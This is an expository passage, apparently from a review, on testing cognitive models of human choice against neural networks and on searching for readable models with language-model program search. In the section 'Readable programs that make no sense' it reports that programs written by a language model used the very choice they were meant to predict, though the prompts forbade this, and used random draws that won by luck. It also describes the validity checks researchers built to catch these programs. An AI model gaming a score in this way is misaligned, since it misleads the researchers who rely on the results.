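For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to the choices a person makes on three trials. The negative log-likelihoods are 0.105, 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.471, so the accuracy is exp(−0.471), or 62%. This is lower than the ordinary average of the three probabilities, 70%, because the formula penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

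Guessing evenly among four options gives 25%. The hand-written model is 35.6 points better than chance and the free network is 43.3 points better, so with six parameters, the hand-written model achieves about 82% of the network's improvement. The figure is about 88% when the percentages are converted back to negative log-likelihoods. The hybrids are an attempt to explain the rest of that improvement.

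### What each step rules out

Letting a network learn the update rule made almost no difference. The gain of 0.2 points could easily have been due to chance, and the rule the network learned was nearly a straight line, much like the original equation. The odd pattern from 2023 was gone. This is strong evidence that the gap isn't caused by different learning rates for good and bad surprises, or by a curved response to large rewards. The network could have represented either one, and neither would have required remembering anything except the old estimate.

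The conclusion applies to a single rule shared by everyone. Individuals might still follow different rules that average out to a nearly straight line.

Adding the estimates of the other options raised accuracy by 4.6 points. A reward of 50 can now have a different effect when the other options are estimated to be worth 10 than when they are estimated at 90. This result counts against every model with the same structure in which an option's new estimate depends only on its own old estimate and the reward.

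The gain doesn't show that people compare the options. In these models, an unchosen option's estimate fades towards its starting value at a fixed rate, so the four estimates together carry some information about how recently the person chose each option. Some of the gain may come from that information.

In Q-learning, the same estimate summarises the past and determines the next choice, so any information the model stores also affects how highly it values an option. The memory step separates these two functions.

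This matters when payoffs rise or fall. Suppose α is 0.3 and an option's estimate starts at 50. If the option pays 80 and then 60, the estimate ends at 59.3. If it pays 40 and then 60, the estimate ends at 50.9. Q-learning is therefore more likely to repeat the choice after the payoff falls than after it rises. People did the opposite, as if they expected a rising payoff to keep rising. In simulations, the context and memory models reproduced this human pattern, but the hand-written model and the free update did not.

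In the memory model, the part that handles rewards has its own internal state, which carries over from trial to trial and doesn't influence choices directly. This state replaces the old estimates as an input to the update. Accuracy rose another 2.9 points and matched the free network's.

Eckstein and colleagues had also tried adding memory by hand. In one variant, the learning rate increases after a surprise:

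α ← w|δ| + (1 − w)α

where δ is the prediction error and w sets how quickly the learning rate changes. Variants of this kind did slightly better than their best hand-written model but were still far behind the network. Just one extra remembered quantity, at least in this form, wasn't enough.

The earlier caution about networks that sort people into types applies especially to this step, because the memory model can store much more information about a person's type than the hand-written model or the free update can.

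The memory model is still much more restricted than the free network. It uses the same update for all four options, and the estimates of unchosen options fade at a fixed rate. The part that handles rewards receives no information about which option was chosen, and the part that handles choices receives none about rewards. The model adds their outputs together. Removing any of these restrictions did not improve prediction, so the data provide no evidence that people combine rewards and choices in a more complicated way in this task.

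Eckstein and colleagues also had the models play the task without any human choices to follow, and compared the results with what people did:

| | Average run of the same choice | Times per block that four trials in a row covered all four options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Free update | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Context | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Separate memory | 7.5 | 4.6 |

The memory model came closest on both measures. People seem to stay with one option for a while and then briefly check all the others. A model that remembers only the last choice can't plan or continue such a sequence. The memory model still produced fewer full rounds of checking than people did. This difference would not have been visible in its score on predicting the next choice.

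### Probing the memory module

Eckstein and colleagues tested what the reward part had learned by taking it out of the fitted model and feeding it every reward from 1 to 100 with its memory in various states. The estimate it produced always rose with the reward, along a curve that flattened at both ends. It produced this estimate without comparing the reward with an earlier estimate.

This differs greatly from Q-learning, which builds up an estimate gradually from an option's own rewards. In the memory model, each new reward replaces the chosen option's estimate, as it would in Q-learning with α = 1, and the memory changes how the model converts rewards into estimates. People may still average an option's rewards to some extent. When someone chooses the same option seven times in a row, the last seven rewards all came from that option, so a memory of recent rewards could partly replace an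 average of that option's rewards.

The memory consists of 32 numbers. The researchers summarised these using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of the numbers that account for most of their variation. The first component mainly controlled how steep the curve was. The higher it was, the smaller the difference in reward needed to change the estimate substantially, so the researchers called it reward sensitivity.

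Reward sensitivity rose a little after a large reward and fell a little after a small one, so it behaved like a running average. Other components changed at different speeds. Some depended only on the last few rewards, and others on the whole history of the block, which could indicate whether payoffs had been generally good or bad.

They also intervened on the memory directly by giving the module the same reward 150 times, putting the resulting memory state into a fresh copy, and testing the copy with a different reward. The new estimates depended strongly on the earlier rewards, and the effect could take several dozen trials to disappear. A fresh module given the same reward repeatedly also produced higher estimates later in the block than at the start, which could make the model explore more at first and exploit more later.

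Eckstein and colleagues compared these states with real behaviour by running the fitted model on each participant's choices and rewards. When reward sensitivity was high, participants were more likely to repeat a choice that had just brought a high reward and less likely to repeat one that had brought a low reward. This is partly to be expected, because the model was fitted to those choices.

The response times are more independent evidence, because the model had never received them. People responded faster when their reward sensitivity was high. The analysis compared each person with themselves, so this result doesn't simply reflect faster people having higher reward sensitivity. It also accounted for practice within and across blocks.

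The result doesn't show that people have a mental quantity corresponding to reward sensitivity. Large rewards raise reward sensitivity, but they also make people more likely to press the same key again, which may be quicker than moving to another one. Eckstein and colleagues don't list key repetition among their controls. Comparing response times only on trials where people repeated their choice would test whether repetition explains the result.

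### What remains unreadable

The memory model is easier to read than the free network because each part has a known job. One part handles rewards, the other handles choices, and memory affects decisions only by changing how these parts respond. But each part contains a recurrent network. With 32 units, the reward part alone has about 1,100 parameters, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of its 32 state variables before fitting.

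"Reward sensitivity" describes the first component well, but later components also shift and stretch the curve, and the full memory mixes all the components. Nobody has yet replaced the module with a few equations and shown that they predict equally well. A researcher can completely plot the states of the small networks described in the previous section, so a sensible next step would be to replace the module with one of those networks and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

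Replacing one part at a time can also miss parts that help only in combination. A flexible update rule gave no benefit on its own, but the context model cannot use its extra estimates without one. The size of each gain also depends on the order of the steps. If Eckstein and colleagues had added memory before context, they would probably have attributed to memory much of the improvement that they attributed to context.

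### From a network to a formula in matrix games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) turned part of what a neural network had learned into a formula that anyone can calculate. They studied games in which two people choose at the same time and each person's payoff depends on both choices. Their dataset has 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people across 2,416 games. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end.

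Here is a game of this kind, with payoffs in points:

| | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 30 for you, 5 for them | 10 for you, 12 for them |
| You pick B | 14 for you, 6 for them | 18 for you, 9 for them |

If you treat your opponent's choice as a coin flip, A is worth 20 on average and B is worth 16, so you pick A. Economists call this level-1 thinking. A level-2 thinker expects a level-1 opponent to pick D, which is worth more to that opponent on average, and therefore picks B. B and D also form the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

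People don't always choose the option they think is better, so the models add noise using the softmax rule with inverse temperature η. The level-1 player, who values A 4 points above B, picks A 60% of the time if η is 0.1 and 88% if η is 0.5. The models also have one parameter for how noisy the player thinks the opponent is and another for how much the player dislikes risk.

Zhu and colleagues measured each model's completeness against a free network. The Nash equilibrium was 22% complete. A model with level-1 thinking, noise and risk aversion, using the same parameters for every game, was 82% complete. They then let small networks set some of those parameters separately for each game. Completeness rose to 96% when the level of thinking was fixed at 2 and networks set both kinds of noise. Letting the level vary as well raised it only to 97%.

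So the large gain came from letting noise depend on the game, and the player's own noise mattered more than beliefs about the opponent's. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to some games being harder to work out than others. To test this explanation, they used LASSO, a kind of regression that drops features that contribute little, to find payoff features that predicted the network's value of η. The features it kept included the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium, how difficult the trade-offs between the options were, how large and variable the payoffs were, and how unequal they were between the players.

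They combined these features into an index of complexity. In games with a high index, people's choices depended less on which option had the higher expected value. People also took longer to choose in those games (correlation 0.21).

Zhu and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 1,008 new people and 500 new games, and asked participants how certain they were that they had made the best choice. The index again predicted how strongly choices followed expected value, and it correlated with response time (0.23) and reported uncertainty (0.24). It accounts for only about 5% or 6% of the variation between games in each of these two measures, but it is calculated entirely from the payoffs, and the network behind it was trained only on choices.

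The index is more readable than the memory module because a researcher can calculate it for a new game without running a network. However, the model that reached 96% completeness still contains networks, and the index is a simplified summary of what one of them learned.

The index also gives noise a different role from the one in Thomas and colleagues' explanation of the gambling data, in which a fixed share of online participants guessed on every problem. Guessing at a constant rate would not explain the pattern here, where the amount of noise changes from game to game in a way that the payoffs partly predict, and people report feeling less certain in the games where their choices are noisier.

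## Searching for explicit programs that predict as well as a network

The hybrid models that came closest to a free network's accuracy still contained small networks that nobody could fully read. Researchers can avoid this by searching only among models written as ordinary computer code. Large language models have made such searches practical because they can write hundreds of candidate programs in an hour or two.

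If the search finds a short program that predicts held-out choices as well as a flexible network, accurate prediction on that task does not require an unreadable model. A failed search is weaker evidence that it does, because the search may have missed a good program.

### The search loop

Many of these searches build on FunSearch, a method that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used on mathematical problems. The user supplies a way to score programs and a starting program, which can be trivial. For choice data, the loop runs as follows:

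1. Software picks a few high-scoring programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with a description of the task.
2. A language model writes a new program that takes in past choices and rewards and returns a probability for each option. Some of the numbers in it are free parameters.
3. A standard optimiser fits those parameters to people's choices.
4. The software scores the fitted program on choices that the optimiser did not use.
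5. The program goes into the database, and the best ones appear in later prompts.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, applied this loop to data from humans and two animal species doing a reward-learning task that modellers had already studied heavily. For all three species, it found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best existing cognitive models.

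Beating the best hand-written model is easier than matching a network. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025) is an earlier version of the work on rats. Its programs also beat the best cognitive model, but an unconstrained network still predicted significantly better, so none of the programs the search found captured all of the network's advantage.

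Other researchers derive equations from a fitted network instead of searching for them in the raw choices. The SPICE method in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* does this with recurrent networks. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* applies the approach to people deciding how much information to gather. The standard model of these decisions, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives a bonus to options the person has sampled only a few times. The formulas derived from networks use the same sample count. They also predicted choices better than UCB in a separate two-option bandit task with 89 participants, so they probably describe more than the quirks of one experiment.

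### Revising a program against a reference

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automates the method of correcting a theory by comparing it with a more accurate predictor, in this case Centaur, a large language model trained on many psychology experiments. In their task, people chose the better of two fictitious products over 96 trials. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew each expert's validity (90%, 80%, 70% or 60%), which is how often the expert was right when they rated the two products differently.

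The search started from three familiar strategies. A weighted-additive chooser adds up the validities of the experts who approve each product. An equal-weighting chooser just counts approvals. A take-the-best chooser follows the most valid expert who rates the products differently and ignores the rest.

In each round, Binz and colleagues fitted the current program to each participant and listed the choices where its negative log-likelihood was at least 0.05 worse than Centaur's. That is a low bar, which a choice passes if Centaur gave it 60% and the program 57%. They gave the list and the code to another language model, Qwen3-32B, and asked for a better program. After five rounds they scored the results with the Akaike information criterion:

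AIC = 2 × negative log-likelihood + 2 × number of parameters

Lower is better, and guessing would score about 133. Centaur scored 72.5. The discovered programs averaged 80.72, and the best reached 71.73.

The best program gives extra weight to the most valid expert. Suppose only the 90% expert approves product A, and the 80% and 70% experts approve product B. A weighted-additive chooser picks B, by 1.5 to 0.9. Doubling the 90% expert's weight makes A win by 1.8 to 1.5. With a large enough extra weight, the program always follows the 90% expert when that expert distinguishes the products, much as take-the-best does. *Centaur* (2024) describes an earlier case where researchers inspected the errors themselves. They found that people sometimes chose the product with fewer approvals because a more valid expert had approved it, and their revised model scored 71.7.

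This is the closest match between a readable program and a large network in these studies, but Binz and colleagues scored each program on the same choices they used to fit its parameters. The AIC's penalty only roughly corrects for that, and it doesn't correct for picking the best of 30 searches. Centaur, by contrast, had not been trained on these participants. A fairer test would fit each program to half of a person's trials and score both models on the other half. Binz and colleagues also say their programs reach the noise ceiling, but if a program really can beat Centaur, Centaur's score is not the ceiling.

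They report that their best program matched the performance of GeCCo, a system that Rmus and colleagues introduced in 2025. GeCCo uses a language model to turn a task description directly into candidate cognitive models. GeCCo therefore also did about as well as Centaur on the expert-ratings task.

### How the scoring changes the winner

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) compared GeCCo with the paper's own system, DisCo, on three human datasets. One came from a two-stage planning task like the one described earlier, one from a learning task with a three-option bandit whose best option changed every 15 trials, and one from a memory task in which people said whether they had seen each word before. Both systems started from a hand-written model and used the same language model to write 200 programs in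 each of five runs.

Kwon and colleagues scored the programs with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the number of observations, rather than 2 as in the AIC. They scored the final programs on new participants, first by fitting the parameters to the first half of each person's trials and scoring the second half, and then by fitting and scoring all the trials together.

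| Task and scoring | Hand-written model | GeCCo | DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, second half | 255.2 | 231.7 | 221.3 |
| Learning, second half | 76.1 | 80.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory, second half | 61.8 | 837.9 | 56.0 |
| Planning, all trials | 478.1 | 384.6 | 384.9 |
| Learning, all trials | 134.1 | 125.4 | 125.0 |
| Memory, all trials | 83.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 |

(The GeCCo figures leave out two of the five runs on each task, because their final programs were invalid.)

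GeCCo beats the hand-written model on all three tasks when the same trials are used for fitting and scoring, but only on the planning task when the trials are separate. Its programs for the memory task became more or less likely to predict "yes" depending on the person's earlier responses. They matched the fitted trials closely but predicted later ones badly, where guessing would have scored about 69. Neither comparison included a flexible network, so the results show improvement over older theories but not how much predictable behaviour the programs still miss.

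In the learning task, both systems replaced the hand-written model's separate learning rates for good and bad surprises with a single learning rate and forgetting. In GeCCo's version, the values of all options fade. In DisCo's, only the values of unchosen options do:

V(i) ← (1 − γ)V(i)

Kwon and colleagues point out that a new prediction follows from this. When a different option becomes the best, people should be slower to switch to it the longer they have gone without choosing it.

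A program can have a better BIC without containing a better idea. The hand-written memory model has one parameter for how well a person tells old words from new and another for how readily they say "yes". Together these can produce any pair of "yes" rates for old and new words. When DisCo started from an almost empty program, its best result also had two parameters and could produce practically any such pair. The two models are therefore nearly the same mapping in different notation, yet DisCo's runs had an average BIC of 51.95, compared with 61.81 for the hand-written model. The gain must come mostly from the fitting or from the limits on the parameters. For example, DisCo's program cannot predict less than a 0.7% chance of "yes" to a new word, so it avoids huge penalties when someone makes a first mistake late in the task.

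### Readable programs that make no sense

Kwon and colleagues' main objection to earlier searches is that a program can predict well and be easy to read while violating the logic of the task. Just before computing the choice probabilities, one program their search produced adds a psychological-sounding "optimism bias" to the value of the option the person is about to choose. If two options have equal values, β is 3 and the bonus is 1, the program always gives the person's actual choice a probability of 95%.

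Some programs used the current choice to predict that same choice, although the prompts forbade it. Scoring on held-out data cannot reveal this, because the program also has access to the held-out choices when it computes its predictions.

Other programs drew random numbers while computing their probabilities, for example to decide whether the person was guessing on that trial. A valid model would average over the cases where the person was guessing and where they were not. A program that draws at random gets a different score each time it runs, so a search may keep it because of a lucky draw.

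DisCo therefore tests every program before scoring it. It checks that the same inputs always give the same outputs and that predictions don't depend on the current choice. It also scrambles later trials and checks that earlier predictions stay the same. A separate step looks for parameters that hardly vary or are highly correlated with each other across people, and prompts the language model to remove or merge them.

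Without either step, searches that started from a model-free learner averaged a BIC of 158 on the planning task, compared with 221 for the full system (lower is better), and one run reached 37. These scores are suspect because up to 17.8% of the programs the search accepted used random draws and up to 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict.

Kwon and colleagues also compared the fitted parameters with facts about the participants. In valid programs that started from the mixture of model-free and model-based learning, participants whose parameters gave more weight to model-based learning tended to be younger and have higher IQ scores, as in earlier research. The correlations were small (about −0.2 with age and between 0.12 and 0.19 with IQ) but appeared in all five runs. Without the validity checks, the pattern appeared in only some runs. In the learning task, even the valid programs'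 parameters rarely correlated with anything the researchers had measured.

The checks catch violations of timing and logic, but a program can pass them and still be psychologically odd. The best planning program found from an almost empty starting point learns a value for each of the two second-stage actions, regardless of place. When it updates the first-stage values, it looks up these action values using the number of the place the person reached. It therefore uses the value of "action 0" as the value of "place 0", although nothing in the task connects them. Every run from this starting point scored better than the hand-written mixture model.

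The best memory program that grew from the hand-written model has another flaw. It limits the parameter for saying "yes" to a range that fits only cautious or neutral responders. Someone who says "yes" to 90% of old words and 30% of new ones leans towards "yes", and no setting of the program's parameters can reproduce those rates. A reader can find both flaws by working through a few lines of code, which would be far harder with a recurrent network, but a good score gives readers little reason to check.

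### Length, clutter and labels

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in a conference abstract on the rat work that some of their evolved programs are hard to read, while others offer insight. The first author explains in a thread, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), that they chose their final programs mostly for accuracy. They also found a frontier along which more accurate programs were less interpretable, so a researcher could choose a simpler program that predicts somewhat less well. Every program on the frontier is explicit and can still be inspected.

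The AIC and BIC do little to keep programs short, because they penalise fitted parameters but not extra lines, conditions or fixed numbers. Binz and colleagues' starting version of take-the-best, for example, is a weighted sum with the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The first weight exceeds the other three combined, so the first expert always prevails. Those four numbers express the whole theory, but the AIC counts only the one parameter that sets how consistently people choose. A language model could write other convenient numbers into a program without increasing the penalty, much as the one-parameter formula described earlier stored a dataset in its parameter's digits. DataDIVER, the system in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, searches for short programs by optimising for simplicity as well as fit.

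One of DisCo's planning programs records the person's last second-stage choice on every trial but never uses it, which is harmless. Misleading labels are more serious. In the memory program that began almost empty, the parameter called "bias" measures how well a person distinguishes old words from new, which psychologists call sensitivity. The program's other parameter measures what psychologists do call bias, a general tendency to say "yes". A researcher who relied on the labels could report poor memory as a change in response style.

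### Searches that run their own experiments

In 2026, two groups built systems that also design experiments, recruit people online and use the results to revise their models. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, which keeps two competing theories, each written as a program. Language models design an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, compare each theory's simulated behaviour with what participants do, and revise or replace the weaker theory.

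Jagadish and colleagues first ran recovery tests on the expert-ratings task. They simulated participants who followed one of the three familiar strategies and started AutoCog with the other two. They then compared how often the true and recovered strategies would choose product B, using mean squared error. After five cycles, the better of the two recovered theories had an error of 0.0025, compared with 0.066 for the starting theories. Recovery was worse with noisy participants. When coin flips replaced three quarters of the responses, the error was 0.029, and some runs ended with a theory of purely random choice.

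They then tried strategies that no psychologist would be likely to propose:

| Simulated strategy | Error |
|---|---|
| Alternate between the options | 0.003 |
| Keep repeating the same choice | 0.005 |
| Choose at random | 0.014 |
| Follow the least valid expert | 0.065 |
| Use only a single expert | 0.141 |
| Go against the majority | 0.214 |

The last two results are poor, since predicting 50% every time for someone who always makes the same choice gives an error of 0.25. Jagadish and colleagues report that AutoCog could find theories that behave like these two strategies if it ran for 20 cycles instead of 5.

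AutoCog ran ten studies with real people, with 25 participants in each. The error of its best theory fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. One of the two final theories raises each expert's validity to a power that differs between people. At a power of 0, all experts count equally, and at 1 the person is a weighted-additive chooser. In the earlier example, where one 90% expert opposes an 80% and a 70% expert, a power of 5 gives 0.59 against 0.50, so the person follows the single expert. Binz and colleagues' program uses a different formula for the same kind of compromise.

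*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system. In its experiments, participants see two sequences of coin flips and say which looks more random. The system starts with four models adapted from the literature and chooses pairs of sequences that should best distinguish the models it is considering. After each experiment, one language model looks for ways the leading program differs from the data, and another writes new programs.

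For their recovery tests, Prystawski and colleagues simulated participants from each of the four models in turn and withheld that model from the system. They also invented "alien" participants who judge a sequence as more random if it has, for example, more heads or longer runs of the same side. In every case, the best discovered program came closer to the true model than the best starting model did. Recovery appeared more accurate for the aliens than for the published models, perhaps because the alien rules are simpler. Recovery was notably worse without the inner loop of criticism and revision.

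They then ran the system three times with real participants, each time in three rounds of 40 people. The best program rates how random a sequence looks by comparing it with a prototype that has a set share of heads and a set rate of switching between heads and tails. Suppose the prototype has 50% heads and switches 60% of the time. HTHTHTHT has the right share of heads but switches every time, so it is far from the prototype. HTTHHHTH has 63% heads and switches 57% of the time, so it is closer to the prototype and looks more random. Another parameter sets how heavily large departures from the prototype count.

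Prystawski and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling directly from people's answers, and found that a model could explain at most 80% of the variation between pairs. The program explained 66%, or 83% of the predictable variation. The best starting model captured about 70% of the predictable variation, so the readable program improved on published theories but still missed about a sixth.

The three runs produced different explanations. The second produced two programs in which each flip, or each streak of identical flips, adds a fixed amount of evidence about randomness. The third produced a variant of one of the starting models that was only slightly better than the original. The winning programs still made similar predictions, with a typical difference of at most 9 percentage points between any two of them. A researcher who had run the system only once could easily have concluded that its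 winning program was the only good explanation.

### Recalling published theories

Language models learn from text that includes the psychology literature, so they may reproduce existing theories when asked for new ones. This matters for claims of discovery and for judging how wide a range of programs a search has covered. The trade-off between accuracy and readability is unaffected, because an old textbook program that matched a network on held-out data would be as good a counterexample as a new one.

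The recovery tests show that these systems can find rules that contradict published theory when such rules are needed to fit the data. AutoCog's trouble with the majority-opposing strategy suggests that the systems are still strongly biased toward familiar ideas. If people used an equally strange rule, a short search might stop at a conventional approximation and treat the behavior it doesn't explain as noise.

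The programs found for real people have mostly been close to known theories. Binz and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Parpart, Jones and Love when discussing models that lie between take-the-best and weighted-additive choice. DisCo added forgetting of unchosen options to its learning model, but the hand-written bandit model that Eckstein and colleagues used already included it.

AutoCog produced a stronger candidate for a new finding in a version of its task where experts give numerical ratings. The theory it generated implies that raising a low rating by one point affects choices more than raising a high rating by one point. This diminishing sensitivity is familiar from theories of money, which may be where the language model got it, but Jagadish and colleagues say nobody had reported it for this kind of choice. They registered the theory's distinctive predictions in advance and confirmed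 them with new participants, whose responses could not have been in any language model's training data.

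## Testing a trained network on inputs where simple models disagree

AutoCog designs experiments in which two theories make different predictions. A researcher can also run this kind of experiment on a trained network instead of on people. The researcher freezes the network's weights, makes up a history of choices and rewards for which two simple models predict different next choices, and checks which prediction the network's output is closer to. This costs almost nothing and allows histories that would be rare in a real experiment. But the result describes the network, and it applies to people only if the network also predicts people's choices correctly on histories like these.

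### The same history for three groups

Dezfouli and colleagues used made-up histories to compare 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy volunteers. The participants pressed two buttons to win snacks, in 12 blocks of 40 seconds. The better button delivered a snack on 8%, 12.5% or 25% of presses, depending on the block, and the other on 5%.

The researchers trained a separate network for each group and gave all three networks the same histories. Each history had ten presses of the right button and then twenty of the left, with rewards on trials the researchers picked.

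In the healthy group's network, a reward made another press of the same button less likely, the opposite of what Q-learning predicts. This effect was smaller if the button had already produced several rewards. The participants' own choices showed the same pattern, which explains how they could tend to switch after a reward and still favour the better button.

Many patients switched back and forth between the buttons. Single presses made up about 45% of runs on one button in the bipolar group and 37% in the depression group, compared with 17% in the healthy group. The networks did not show this switching at first, because the made-up histories began with a run of ten and a short run usually followed another short run.

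Dezfouli and colleagues wrote a history that ended right, left, right, left, and let each network continue it by taking its most probable choice each time. The networks for the two patient groups kept alternating, but the healthy group's network did not. The researchers knew to try this history only because they had looked at the real choices. They warn that the histories a researcher selects can change how they interpret a network.

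The networks were not much use for diagnosis. Dezfouli and colleagues left each person out of the training, then assigned them to the group whose network best predicted their choices. This method classified 52% of people correctly, compared with 50% and 46% for two simpler models that could not reproduce the longer oscillations. Guessing would be correct about a third of the time. Most of the patients were also taking medication, so the differences between the groups may not come from the illnesses.

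*Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* (2024) takes a different approach to data from the same participants. Its network estimates the parameters of a Q-learning model, including one for the tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, so the estimates already have a psychological interpretation.

### Q-learning against a model that never sees rewards

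Fintz and colleagues used two simpler models to characterise a network fitted to 965 people in the four-option task. The network is an LSTM that predicts a person's next choice from their last four choices and rewards. One of the simpler models is Q-learning. The other is an LSTM with the same design, trained on the same choices without the rewards, so it can learn only which choices tend to follow which.

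The full network predicted 72.3% of choices correctly, the reward-blind model 69.9%, and Q-learning 68.2%. Q-learning receives all the rewards and the reward-blind model receives none, but choices carry some information about rewards, since someone who has picked the same option four times in a row was probably earning well from it. The full network's lead over Q-learning was largest when the options paid similar amounts. When one option was clearly best, people mostly kept choosing it, and all the models could predict that.

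Fintz and colleagues then gave the models made-up histories of four trials. They combined three patterns of choice (the same option every time, two options in alternation, or all four in turn) with constant, rising or falling rewards. Here are four of the nine examples they print, with the probabilities of options 1 to 4 in order:

| Choices | Rewards | Q-learning | Reward-blind model | Full network |
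|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.78, 0.14, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.24, 0.18, 0.08 | 0.74, 0.07, 0.10, 0.08 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.14, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.11, 0.32, 0.45, 0.12 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20, 30, 70, 80 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.35, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.08, 0.82 |

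To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖R) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a)/R(a))

This is the extra negative log-likelihood per trial from predicting with R when the choices follow P. It is zero only when P and R are identical. In the first row, with the full network as P and Q-learning as R, the four terms are 1.12 − 0.10 − 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.85. Swapping P and R gives 0.84, so the two directions sum to about 1.7. For the full network and the reward-blind model, they sum to about 0.01. Fintz and colleagues use half the sum as their distance, which is 0.84 between the network and Q-learning and 0.006 between the network and the reward-blind model.

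In the third row, the choices are the same but the reward falls. The network now predicts a switch, and its distance is 0.11 to Q-learning and 1.23 to the reward-blind model. In the fourth row, Q-learning is again much closer (0.32 against 2.03), because the network predicts a return to the option that just gave a reward of 80.

Fintz and colleagues conclude that the network encodes two strategies, maximising reward and repeating patterns of choice. They suggest that people mix the two and rely more on patterns when no option is clearly best.

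### Other explanations for the match

One of the two simple models is almost always closer to the network's prediction, even when both are far from it. For example, after choices of 1, 2, 1, 2 with rewards of 20, 30, 70 and 80, the network gives option 2 a probability of 0.90. Q-learning is the closer model, but it gives option 2 a probability of only 0.38.

The disagreement in the first row depends partly on how Fintz and colleagues set up Q-learning. All the estimates start at 50, so a reward of 40 lowers the estimate for option 1 below the other three. The printed probabilities imply a learning rate of about 0.75 and an inverse temperature of about 0.04. If the estimates had started at 30, a model with those values would give option 1 a probability of 0.33 and each of the others 0.22. It would also predict another choice of option 1, but with a much lower probability than the network does.

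Fintz and colleagues deliberately chose a simple version of Q-learning, which has no term for habit. If the model adds a bonus of 4.7 to the score of the option chosen last in the softmax rule, and the inverse temperature is 0.24, it gives option 1 a probability of 0.77 in the first row and 0.11 in the third, the same probabilities as the network. These values match only two rows of a table and might not fit people well, but they show that a model can explain either row without a separate strategy for completing patterns.

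The second row is harder to explain this way. The same model gives option 2, the last one chosen, a probability of 0.85, but the network gives option 1 a probability of 0.74. The network has apparently learned that people who alternate tend to keep alternating. The second row is therefore better evidence than the first that the network has learned patterns, even though the distances in the second row are less striking (0.18 to the reward-blind model and 0.68 to Q-learning).

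The network could also be distinguishing between people. Suppose 5% of participants always press the same key, and the rest have a 0.3 probability of repeating a choice that has just earned 40 points. Among participants who have chosen one option four times in a row and earned 40 points each time, about 66% are people who always press the same key. The best prediction for this group is a 76% chance of another repeat, which is almost the same as the network's prediction, even though nobody in the example mixes two strategies. Fintz and colleagues found some participants whose choices Q-learning predicted badly and the network predicted well, so differences between people probably explain some of the result.

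The reward-blind model is a good control for the effect of rewards because it differs from the full network only in not receiving them. But it is also an LSTM that nobody can read, so Fintz and colleagues had to test it to find out what it does. Its most probable choice continued the pattern in over 94% of their made-up histories. Its predictions also reflect rewards indirectly, since people mostly stay with an option when it gives good rewards. A close match to this model therefore doesn't show that the full network is predicting behaviour unrelated to reward.

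None of the made-up histories occurred in the data. Some are realistic, because four different options can easily pay 20, 30, 70 and 80. But payoffs drifted with a standard deviation of only 2.8 points per trial, so an option that dropped by 20 points three times in a row would have been extremely rare. The network's prediction in the third row is an extrapolation, and nobody checked it against people's behavior.

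The network receives only the last four trials, so it cannot represent a strategy that depends on the last several dozen, such as one with the slow effects that Eckstein and colleagues found in their memory module. Fintz and colleagues chose the four-trial window to keep the model simple, although longer windows improved accuracy somewhat.

Similar outputs don't show that the network contains two strategies, because it could compute all these predictions with a single rule that has no separate parts for rewards and patterns. To find out, a researcher would have to change the network's internal states and see what happens to its predictions.

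### Calculating which inputs to use

Researchers can also search for the inputs on which models disagree most, instead of designing them by hand. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did this with image-recognition networks in *Controversial stimuli*. Accurate networks mostly agree on ordinary test images, although they may rely on very different features, some of which people never use. Ordinary images are therefore poor at distinguishing these networks.

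Suppose the aim is an image that model A recognises as a 7 and model B as a 3. Golan and colleagues score each candidate image as follows:

controversy = the smallest of p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3) and 1 − p_B(7)

If model A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, and model B gives 0.15 for a 7 and 0.8 for a 3, the score is 0.8. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because a model may detect both digits or neither. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues used only images that scored at least 0.75. A person's judgment of such an image can't agree with both models, so it must be evidence against at least one of them.

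In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. Most of the nine models had learned only to assign labels to images. Images made so that two of these models would disagree usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models. The model that best predicted people's ratings had instead learned what images of each digit look like, and it classified a new image by finding the digit that best accounted for it.

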